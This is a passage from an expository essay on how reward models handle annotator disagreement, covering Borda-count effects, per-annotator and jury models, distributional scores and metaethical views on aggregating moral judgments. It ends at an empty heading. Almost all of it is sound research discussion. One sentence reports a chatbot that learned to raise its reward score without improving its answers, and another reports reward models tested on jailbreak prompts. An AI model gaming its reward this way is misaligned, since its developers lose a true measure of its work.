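Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, also include random mistakes and differences in the criterion that annotators were applying. They prove that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of winning when people compare it with the other answers.

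The proof considers the scores at which the loss is smallest. At that point, no small change to any answer's score would reduce the loss. For each answer, this means that

total of its predicted win probabilities = total of its actual win probabilities

where both totals run over all the other answers. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total. The answer with more actual wins must therefore have the higher score.

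The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and scores that can take any value. Real datasets often contain only two answers per prompt, and a neural network has to generalise from one prompt to another. The theorem therefore describes the result of training under ideal conditions, and a particular reward model may differ from it.

The Borda count is not the same as majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers:

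| Answer | Value to users | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.25 |

In one example, 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, 60% prefer A to C, and A has the highest average value. Training still ranks B first, because B beats C 90% of the time. Without C in the dataset, A would have ranked above B. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer happened to include.

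### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Some users would benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but most users have high incomes and prefer other content.

Suppose 80% of users gain 1 from the other content and nothing from the aid information, while 20% gain 20 from the aid information and nothing from the other content. The average value is 0.2 × 20 = 4 for the aid information and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the other content. But 80% of users choose the other content, so the reward model scores it 1.39 higher and the chatbot learns to leave the aid information out. Each comparison records which answer a user prefers but not how much they prefer it.

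Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by average value when people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. Random mistakes might meet this condition, but differences in values often will not, because some answers divide people far more than others.

A better algorithm would not solve the problem in general. Suppose everyone values answer A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the people prefer A and half prefer B, so even unlimited comparisons would not show which answer is better on average.

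Asking people to rate the value of each answer would provide the missing information if they all used the same scale. But on a 1-to-5 form, a student who stands to gain 20 can only choose 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Why annotators might misreport

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by giving false rankings. Suppose five students judge three answers from the college chatbot. Three of them like the essay advice best, then the aid information, then an off-topic answer. The other two also like the off-topic answer least, but prefer the aid information to the essay advice.

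If everyone is honest, the essay advice beats the aid information 60% of the time and always beats the off-topic answer, so its average win rate is 80%. The aid information beats the essay advice 40% of the time and always beats the off-topic answer, so its average is 70%. Suppose the two students who want aid information pretend to prefer the off-topic answer to the essay advice. The essay advice's average then falls to 60%, and the aid information ranks first, still at 70%.

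These false answers help the students who may have the most at stake, but the other students can also answer falsely. If the three students who prefer essay advice pretend to like the off-topic answer more than the aid information, the essay advice returns to first place with 60%. The off-topic answer comes second with 50%, although every student thinks it is the worst.

Misreporting does not help when there are only two answers, because a false choice adds a vote for the answer the person likes less. With more answers, annotators would have to guess how other people will judge and which comparisons the developer will use in order to gain from misreporting. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the incentive exists but do not measure how often people act on it. Users who expect to use the chatbot themselves probably have more reason to misreport than paid annotators do. Asking the same question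 again would not reveal misreporting if the person gave the same false answer each time.

### How reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators in both datasets often disagreed about matters such as the length of an answer. Some models learned from a single aggregated label per pair and others from every annotator's label.

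The reward models favoured one answer almost as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. One HelpSteer2 model, trained to predict aggregated helpfulness ratings, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, 1.34 points apart when they had significant preferences in both directions, and 0.86 points apart when most of them called the pair a tie.

On MultiPref, training a Bradley–Terry model on every label made it less confident in general, which did not help it pick out the pairs that divided people. The average probability it gave to the answer it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties.

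Zhang and colleagues measured how well reward models detect disagreement using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a model predicts more disagreement for a random pair on which people sharply disagreed than for a random pair on which they agreed. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a standard reward model, a smaller score gap counts as a prediction of more disagreement. These models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than chance. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model trained on every label scored 0.438, and the one trained on aggregated labels scored 0.458.

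### Training on the vote share

The simplest alternative is to train on soft labels, which are the shares of annotators who preferred each answer. The model still produces one score per answer. With four annotators, the target score gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for a 3–1 vote and 0 for a 2–2 vote.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two answers' scores. Two answers that split people into opposing camps get the same gap as two answers that everyone likes equally, so a developer who looks only at the scores cannot tell the two cases apart.

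The effect on accuracy also varies. Fang and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters and tested how often they picked the better answer on the RewardBench benchmark. Soft labels gave lower accuracy than majority labels when the models were trained on MultiPref (71.7% compared with 75.9%), but higher accuracy when they were trained on a similar dataset, HelpSteer3 (79.4% compared with 77.7%).

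### One output per annotator

A model can also predict each annotator's label separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) proposed doing this with a shared network and a separate final layer for each annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues later tested a toxicity model with the same structure. The training data consist of texts, labels and an anonymous ID for each annotator. Each annotator has labelled only some of the texts, so the loss counts only the labels that exist. For a new text, the model predicts every annotator's label, and the developer can combine the predictions or keep them separate.

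This avoids a problem with majority labels, which can give a model contradictory examples even when each annotator is consistent. If different people judge two posts containing the same phrase, for example, the majority may find the phrase offensive in one post and harmless in the other.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the method on hate speech and six emotions. It predicted majority labels as well as or better than a model trained on them directly. The spread of its predictions also matched annotators' disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty did. But the hate speech data suited the method unusually well, because its 18 annotators had given an average of about 4,800 labels each.

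The separate layers work less well when annotators have given few labels. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) compared the method with a model that gives everyone the same prediction. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, to score how well each model matched individual annotators.

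| Task | Same prediction for everyone | Separate layer per annotator | Vector per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

Using a separate layer for each annotator produced worse results than ignoring the differences between annotators, although the margins of error overlap for irony and toxicity. Mokhberian and colleagues attribute the worse results to annotators with too few labels to train a layer. Their own method, in the last column, represents each annotator as a vector, a list of numbers that the model adds to its representation of the text. All annotators share one final layer, and training moves the vectors of people who give the same labels closer together. The model can therefore use the labels of people who judge alike to learn about someone with few labels.

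*Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators who tend to agree and gives each group one output. This was more accurate than majority labels or one output per annotator, and it required less computation than the latter. It may work less well for someone like the one annotator who recognises the coded insult, because that person may be grouped with people who miss it.

All these models predict the judgments of the people in the dataset. If those 18 or 80 people do not represent the system's users, predicting each of them accurately will not make the dataset representative. An annotator's layer or vector, like an ID number, does not help predict a new annotator's judgments.

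*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) compares three training methods, which use majority labels, soft labels or a separate output for each annotator. The data were 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect had marked every comment in it as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two language models with each method and used four test sets, giving eight comparisons between any two methods.

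The three methods were about equally good at predicting the majority label. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to people's vote shares on disputed comments in seven of the eight comparisons, but made them less accurate on unanimous comments in six. Soft labels would produce both results if they mainly pulled predictions towards the middle, whether or not people disagreed.

None of the methods reliably identified the disputed comments. The highest AUROC was 0.672, and a simple model based on word frequencies scored 0.586 on the same test set. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger language model, scored between 0.537 and 0.620 when asked how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist.

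### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, introduced, also predicts individual annotators' labels but requires the developer to choose whose predictions count. The training data must include some characteristics of the annotators, such as gender or ethnicity. The system then works as follows:

1. The developer decides how many seats on the jury go to people with each characteristic.
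2. The system fills the seats with annotators drawn at random from the dataset and predicts how each of them would label the new text.
3. It averages the predictions and repeats the draw many times.
4. It takes the median of these averages as the verdict and shows the developer how the juries judged.

Suppose the model predicts that a Black woman in the dataset has an 80% chance of finding the job reference "a strong Black woman who never needs help" demeaning, and that anyone else has a 20% chance. On a jury of 12 with two Black women, the expected share who call it demeaning is (2 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 12 = 0.30. With eight Black women, the share is (8 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2) / 12 = 0.60, which changes the majority verdict to demeaning.

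A majority vote also gives some people more influence than others, depending on who happened to sign up as an annotator. Jury learning requires the developer to set that influence openly, so others can challenge it. It does not help the developer choose a fair jury, which requires deciding who should have influence rather than predicting how people will label.

The verdict also depends on the accuracy of the predictions. If the dataset includes only three Black women, a jury with eight seats for Black women still relies on how those three people label. The simulated jurors also cannot exchange reasons.

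### Scores with a spread

Another approach is to give each answer a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. Its training data are ordinary preference pairs, and it does not need to know who judged them. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the probability that someone prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

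where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Another version predicts the probability of each of ten evenly spaced scores.

They tested the method on a dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in some pairs and the less harmful answer in others. The prompts made it easy to guess which criterion applied, so the researchers made the criterion hidden context by having GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the other criterion. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully.

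| Training data and scoring | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and spread, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, mean and spread, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
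| Both, ten scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of an answer's distribution, so it is low for answers that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. Suppose a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safe refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is 2 − 2.33 × 1 = −0.33, compared with 1 − 2.33 × 0.2 ≈ 0.53 for the refusal. Predicting a spread reduced the preference for harmful answers only when the researchers used the cautious score.

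Cautious scoring can also work against a minority. In the college example, the aid information has a mean value of 4 and a standard deviation of 8. If a model treated these values as normally distributed, the 1st percentile would be about −14.6, compared with −0.1 for the other content. Cautious scoring would reject the aid information even though it harms nobody, because a normal distribution is symmetrical, so a large benefit for a few people raises the estimated chance of an equally large loss for others. The version with ten separate scores does not assume symmetry.

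The researchers created the hidden context in that test themselves, and it concerned two criteria rather than differences between people. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean-and-spread model did poorly on real disagreement, with an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. Its accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred was 53% and 57%, compared with about 65% to 68% for standard models.

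Their own version uses more of what annotators reported. It counts scores less than 0.5 apart as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training then matches the predicted share of annotators in each category to the actual share. Suppose two answers have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call them tied and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call them tied and 23% will have a significant preference in each direction. A standard model would give a score gap of 0 in both cases.

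This version reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, where the best standard model scored 0.458. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts how many people will give each rating from 1 to 5 scored 0.648, compared with 0.489. Both gains are about 0.16, with little or no loss of accuracy, but part of each gain is due to the standard models scoring below chance (0.5). Even at 0.648, the model ranks a divided pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

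Zhang and colleagues used the second model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores chatbots on real users' requests. Of the 50 prompts the model predicted would be most divisive, 21 involved a dispute about whether to comply, and the AI judge favoured compliance in all 21. A chatbot that refuses whenever some people object would therefore lose points for following a consistent policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. This would be fairer to that chatbot, but developers would need other tests to see how it handles contested requests.

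### Fixing the scale with anchors

Preference pairs alone do not determine the means and standard deviations. If answers A and B have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 each, the formula gives A a 76% chance of winning. It gives the same result if the means are 20 and 10 and the standard deviations are 10 each. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every mean, never changes the predictions. A standard deviation of 10 therefore has no meaning by itself. In the models they trained on pairs alone, the estimated means and standard deviations were also strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information beyond the means.

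Their solution is to add two labels, called anchors, to individual answers. One records whether the answer's quality is above a low threshold, and the other whether it is above a high threshold. Two thresholds are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution because they give two equations for two unknowns. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 50% chance of passing the high one. The low threshold is then one standard deviation below the mean and the high threshold is at the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the chances were 69% and 50%, the low threshold would be only half a standard deviation below the mean, so the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2.

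After training on MultiPref, models with anchors picked the better answer in RewardBench 78.4% to 82.1% of the time, compared with 73.2% for a mean-and-spread model without them. But on another benchmark, one anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels. When Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a chatbot, the anchored models continued to give good results, but a chatbot trained with the unanchored model soon learned to raise its score without improving its answers.

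Existing datasets rarely include anchor labels, so the researchers produced them from the scores of another reward model or an AI judge. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying a stronger model's scores, which the models without anchors could not do. Each answer also received only one machine score, so the anchors can fix the scale, but the evidence about how people differ still comes only from the preference pairs. A developer could instead ask several annotators whether each answer is bad, acceptable or good, which would cost more but would measure their differences directly.

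### Models trained on different groups' feedback

Developers can also change whose judgments they use without changing the training method. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, an AAAI-26 conference paper by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, tested the effect of this choice. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five AI answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

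The researchers then trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
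| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The paper reports these differences as roughly three to five percentage points. They are statistically significant but small, and each appeared only in the quality being rated. For instance, training on women's ratings of toxicity did not significantly change emotional awareness.

The differences do not show that one group's feedback was better. Black participants had rated the same answers higher for emotional awareness than white participants had, so the two groups may understand it differently. GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to the models trained on each group's feedback. Its scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but they do not show how Black participants would have rated the models trained on their own feedback.

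In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings but handled disagreement in five ways. They compared each model with the same model before this training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| First person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
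| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Using all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority rating. Ali and colleagues present this as evidence that disagreement contains a useful signal. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, and they treat the two methods as comparable. Averaging also discards the record of who disagreed, so most of the advantage over majority voting must come from something the average keeps. This may be the strength of the ratings. For example, ratings of 4, 4 and 1 have a majority of 4 but an average of 3. In a related test, a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198.

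The amount of data may also explain part of the result. People fully agreed on only about 15% of the answers, so the method that used only those answers had far fewer examples to learn from. Using all the ratings provided about three times as many examples as using one rating per answer. To separate the value of disagreement from the value of more data, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with training sets of equal size.

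## From divided judgments to a decision

If a model correctly predicts that 60% of people will call the restaurant manager's shift policy unfair, its developer still does not know whether the policy is unfair, or what a chatbot should say to a user who asks, because the prediction only describes people's judgments. Reaching a verdict also requires a premise about why those judgments matter, and that premise largely determines whether a team should average the labels, weight them or keep them all.

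### The missing premise

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives an example of the problem: few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion does not follow, because how people behave does not establish how they should behave. Philosophers call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, or deriving an "ought" from an "is".

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, find the same mistake in proposals to test self-driving cars against data from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The data show what players say they would do, so a car that matches their average answer agrees with them but does not necessarily choose rightly. Moral dilemmas also make poor test questions because, according to LaCroix and Luccioni,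 philosophers design them to have no right answer.

A developer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* rejects this premise as "unacceptable on its face". If most people in a dataset thought that widows should not own property, a system built on the premise would have to reflect that view. The premise also does not specify whose preferences count, and Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the alignment papers they reviewed did not name a particular group. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that preferences do not capture the content of people's values.

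A better premise would explain why people's judgments bear on what is right. Metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of morality, offers several explanations.

### If moral questions have true answers

Moral realists hold that moral claims report facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, each label is testimony about whether the shift policy is unfair, and a split vote means some annotators are mistaken.

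This view fits the idea of ground truth best, and it supports averaging if annotators are independent and usually right. Suppose 100 annotators judge the policy, 60 call it unfair, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If each annotator is right with probability 0.6, the 20-vote margin favours "unfair" by (0.6 / 0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. If each is right with probability 0.4, because many annotators share a prejudice about the subject, the same vote favours "fair" by the same odds. Without agreed answers to moral questions, researchers cannot check which case applies. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that anyone who builds an ethics benchmark assumes that moral facts exist and that we can know them, and that philosophers dispute both assumptions.

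Realism also supports weighting the labels if the team can identify the better judges, as standpoint theorists hope to do for some subjects. It supports keeping all the labels, but only as a precaution until the team knows which ones are wrong.

### If truth depends on the group

Moral relativists hold that the truth of a moral judgment depends on a context, such as a culture or a person's own attitudes. Suppose 80% of annotators in one community call the shift policy unfair, and 30% do in another of the same size. If each community has its own moral truth, the pooled figure of 55% mixes answers to two different questions. The team should then keep the communities' labels separate, though it could still average within each. If truth instead depends on the individual, each sincere label is correct for the person who gave it, and even an average within one community mixes answers to different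 questions.

Relativism therefore gives strong perspectivism its most direct support, but it offers little help with decisions. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) repeats the common criticism that relativists have no criterion for choosing between conflicting moral systems. If the restaurant employs people from both communities, it still needs one shift policy. The team would also have to decide which groups have their own truths, since one annotator may belong to a religion, a profession and a country with different standards. And if a community's majority sets its standard, a reformer who opposes an accepted practice is wrong by definition, which few people believe.

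LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that AI researchers talk about values instead of ethics, which could avoid part of this dispute. Everyone can agree that values differ between people, so researchers who use the word have to say which values they mean and whose. Specifying them makes the description clearer but does not justify acting on those values.

### If moral judgments express attitudes

Non-cognitivists think that moral judgments cannot be true or false. According to emotivism, one version of this view, an annotator who calls the shift policy unfair is expressing disapproval, much as someone might by booing. If two annotators disagree, the restaurant's policy cannot follow both of their attitudes, but neither annotator has made a factual mistake.

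The labels are then like survey data. The full distribution describes people's attitudes best, and an average is a convenient summary, but there is no correct answer for the average to estimate. Dawid–Skene weights also lose their justification, because they reflect how reliably each person identifies a correct answer. A team could still discount a label that rests on a factual mistake, such as the belief that the manager had cut parents' wages. It would also have more reason to ask how strongly people feel, since mild disapproval and outrage are different attitudes.

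Error theorists agree that there are no moral facts, but they think people try to state such facts when they make moral claims, so all those claims are false. On this view, the labels show only what people believe. Neither theory gives a developer a way to turn divided attitudes into a rule. The developer needs a practical reason for choosing one, such as avoiding conflict or giving everyone a say.

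### If a fair procedure decides

Another view is that when people disagree, the right answer is the one a fair procedure would produce. Google DeepMind (2020) discusses two kinds of procedure for choosing AI principles. One is to work out what people would choose in an imagined situation that is fair to everyone. They would plausibly want AI to be safe and under human control, with widely shared benefits. The other is to combine people's actual views. Google DeepMind considers voting and broad deliberation more promising for this than a formula that merges individual preferences into one ranking, which is roughly what a reward model does.

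In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk based on work with Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel (2025) argues that developers should align AI with principles that come from fair processes, because developers can justify such principles to the public. In the abstract, he also criticises the goal of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless" because it gives too little guidance to systems that serve many parties.

A labelling job is seldom a fair procedure in this sense. A platform recruits the annotators, they usually judge alone, and they may not know that their answers will affect other people's chatbots. Their vote therefore lacks the authority of an election, but a deliberating body can learn from their labels and reasons what people object to. On this view, a team should keep the labels until that body has considered them, then combine them however the procedure requires, possibly by simple majority vote.

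A fair procedure might also give some people more weight because they have more at stake, whether or not they are better judges. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, which draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that randomness has a role in doing so. For example, if one worker's claim to a well-paid shift is twice as strong as another's, a weighted lottery would give the first worker two chances in three. A rule that always favoured the stronger claim would leave the second worker with no chance.

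### Two reasons to keep disagreement

Fazelpour and Fleisher defend disagreement mainly as a means to better knowledge, so they value only disagreement relevant to the task. They also value a sound process in its own right, because it makes people state and justify their assumptions.

Xu and colleagues go further and call human label variation a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself. They want developers to preserve it because it embodies the plurality of human values, even where it does not improve a model. This argument covers a case that the other defence does not. A team that already knows exactly why people divide over the shift policy may learn nothing from another hundred labels, but the people on the losing side may still have a claim to appear in the record.

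Prejudice is a hard case for this position. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt from a manager who thinks women are "too emotional" to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Suppose a few annotators sincerely prefer an answer that helps the manager. They read the instructions, clicked the button they meant to click and would answer the same way next month. Xu and colleagues give carelessness, misunderstood instructions and technical faults as examples of annotation error, so these labels do not count as errors.

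Xu and colleagues restrict the term to "legitimate" disagreement. If every sincere judgment is legitimate, their principle gives value to prejudiced judgments. If only reasonable judgments are legitimate, somebody has to decide which are reasonable, and that decision determines which labels the team protects.

Disagreement that rests on a false belief raises a similar doubt. Suppose two annotators call the shift policy fair because they think the parents turned down the best-paid shifts. They then learn that the manager never offered the parents those shifts, and they change their labels. The disagreement is gone, and nothing of value seems to have been lost. Fazelpour and Fleisher can explain why, because on their view the disagreement was useful for leading someone to check.

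Xu and colleagues could reply that hearing each person is valuable in itself, whatever that person's opinion is worth. A team would then keep the prejudiced labels on record without letting them influence the chatbot. This is more plausible, but it justifies archiving the labels, not training on all of them. An archive is also useful in practice, because a team that cannot reliably tell errors from real variation will lose some of both if it deletes labels freely.

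### One contested request

A team's chatbot has to respond to users whatever the team thinks about metaethics. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats alignment as a question of governance, which means deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help write a harsh satire of a small religion. The developer has asked annotators to rate three possible responses from 0 to 10. One in five annotators belongs to the religion. For simplicity, assume that all members give the same ratings as each other, and that all non-members do too.

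| Response | Non-members (80%) | Members (20%) | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the harsh satire | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 |
| Write a milder version | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Refuse | 2 | 7 | 3.0 | 2 |

Under majority rule, the chatbot writes the harsh satire. The rule is simple and counts everyone equally, but it ignores how strongly the religion's members object. Its result also depends on who votes, so in a country where 80% of people belonged to the religion, the majority would vote to refuse the same request. A chatbot that followed local majorities would therefore write harsh satire about minority religions but not about the dominant one.

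A developer could instead protect the worst-off group by choosing the response whose lowest group rating is highest. Xu and colleagues cite a training method of this kind, MaxMin-RLHF. Here the rule selects the milder version, which nobody rates below 5, even though most people prefer a different response. The result depends on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose satirists form their own group and rate the harsh version 10 and the other two responses 0. The lowest group rating is then 1 for the harsh version and 0 for each of the others, so the rule selects the harsh version.

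Xu and colleagues also propose measuring "minority regret", which is how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model built for it. For the religion's members, the regret is 6 points for the harsh version, 2 for the milder one and 0 for a refusal. A developer who minimised only this figure would have the model refuse, so two ways of protecting the same minority give different answers.

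A developer who chooses a jury decides openly who has influence. If 12 jurors choose between the harsh version and a refusal, giving members five seats leads to the harsh version, and giving them seven leads to a refusal. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven" and urge teams to state which they have chosen, so that others can object. In this case it is unclear who the experts are. Believers know how the mockery feels, satirists know what the form requires, and former members may know about abuses that deserve satire.

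If people disagree because they are imagining different situations, a clarifying question would help. The chatbot could ask whether the user plans to perform the satire at a comedy night or send it to a colleague who belongs to the religion, because many people who accept the first would oppose the second. The chatbot can still give any response after asking, but the question delays the user, who may also lie. It will not satisfy anyone who thinks that mocking a religion is always wrong. It also doesn't consult the people the satire is about.

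Personalising the chatbot has the same limit. A user who enjoys harsh satire would get it, whatever the religion's members thought. Fleisig and colleagues argue that personalisation changes the problem without removing it, since a developer must still decide when to adapt to the user. They also warn that personalisation could reinforce misinformation a user already believes.

The chatbot could also explain why some people value religious satire and others find it degrading. This would preserve more of the annotators' reasons than any other option, and it would be a good answer to "Is it wrong to mock a religion?" But the user asked for a satire, so giving an explanation instead would be a polite way of refusing the request.

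Those reasons may still help the chatbot find a better response. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) separates agreement on a verdict from agreement on the moral grounds for it. Two annotators may both want a refusal, one because they object to insulting ordinary believers and the other because they object to ridiculing anything sacred. A satire aimed at wealthy clergy might satisfy the first but not the second, and their labels alone would not show this difference. Fleisig and colleagues similarly note that two people may seem to disagree because one wants an answer that does not discriminate and the other wants a short one, even though a single answer can be both.

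### The case for one published standard

The remaining option is to publish a rule in advance and apply it to everyone. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the example that a model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". On a natural reading of this rule, the chatbot would help with the satire whichever religion it mocked.

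This consistency is an advantage over both local majorities and a system that mirrors people's division. Xu and colleagues propose a measure, "pluralism fidelity", which compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. If 80% of people would write the satire and 20% would refuse, a model with a perfect score would write it for four users in five and refuse the fifth, with no reason for treating that user differently.

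A published rule also makes the developer accountable. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* points out that publication lets outsiders see whether a response was intended and whether the company has kept to its own rules, which is useful even if the rules are bad. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a public reference point that people can criticise and help improve. Published rules make the chatbot predictable as well, so a comedy writer can find out whether it will help before starting a project.

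The drawback is that the same people may lose every time. A rule that always permits satire would give the religion's members no concession, and a company can apply an unjust rule consistently. Publishing a rule also doesn't settle what it means. OpenAI says that the line about the opinion spectrum allows many interpretations, which could lead a model to rank the same answers differently.

A developer who publishes no rule still sets limits. Fleisig and colleagues observe that researchers who want to preserve disagreement usually limit what they will accept, but often don't state those limits. If a majority vote sets the limits, people cannot easily identify them, let alone challenge them.

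### A binding ruling with recorded dissents

Xu and colleagues suggest combining a single decision with a record of disagreement, as courts do. When judges cannot agree, the court issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions. The dissents hold the court to account and give later judges arguments to draw on.

In the satire case, the developer might publish a rule that the chatbot will help mock any religion's doctrines and leaders but will not write material to harass a particular person. The developer would also publish the strongest objections, the number of annotators who made them and its reasons for rejecting them. Users would get predictable answers, and the religion's members would see that the developer had considered their case. If evidence later showed that such satire led to harassment, a reviewer could return to the objections without starting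 again.

The comparison holds only if the dissents include reasons, because minority labels alone give a later reviewer no argument to consider. A dissent can also change the rule only if somebody has the job of reading it and the power to reopen the decision.

### Equal and proportional presentation

A chatbot that sets out several views has to decide how much room to give each. Xu and colleagues describe an inference item in which 100 annotators judged whether "advances in electronics come in waves" follows from the statement that technological advances generally do. Of these, 82 said yes, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. Giving the three responses equal space would create false balance by suggesting that people are evenly divided. In a proportional answer, the chatbot would say that most people accept the inference and a minority do not, and would mention the single judgment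 of contradiction only if there was a reason behind it.

"Proportional" can mean proportional to opinion or to evidence, and the two may conflict. Suppose nine out of ten good studies support a medical treatment, but 60% of the public thinks it does not work. Supporters of the treatment should get 90% of the space if it is divided by evidence, but 40% if it is divided by opinion. A model with perfect pluralism fidelity would tell 60% of its users that the treatment does not work. Matching public opinion makes sense when a question is about what the public thinks, but not when it is about whether a treatment works.

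Many questions have a factual part and a moral part. One prompt in Hitzig and colleagues' dataset is about whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. A participant wanted the answer to stay neutral "unless there is overwhelming evidence" on one side. That is a good rule for the factual part, such as whether the payments lead people to work less, but evidence alone cannot settle how to weigh lower poverty against higher taxes.

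For the moral part, a chatbot could explain each serious position at similar length and say separately how many people hold it. Allotting space by popularity would have left little room for critics of slavery in societies where most people accepted it. Someone still has to judge which positions are serious. For example, the hiring manager's claim that women are too emotional to lead is a stereotype, and presenting it as one side of a debate would mislead the reader.

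### How OpenAI used divided judgments

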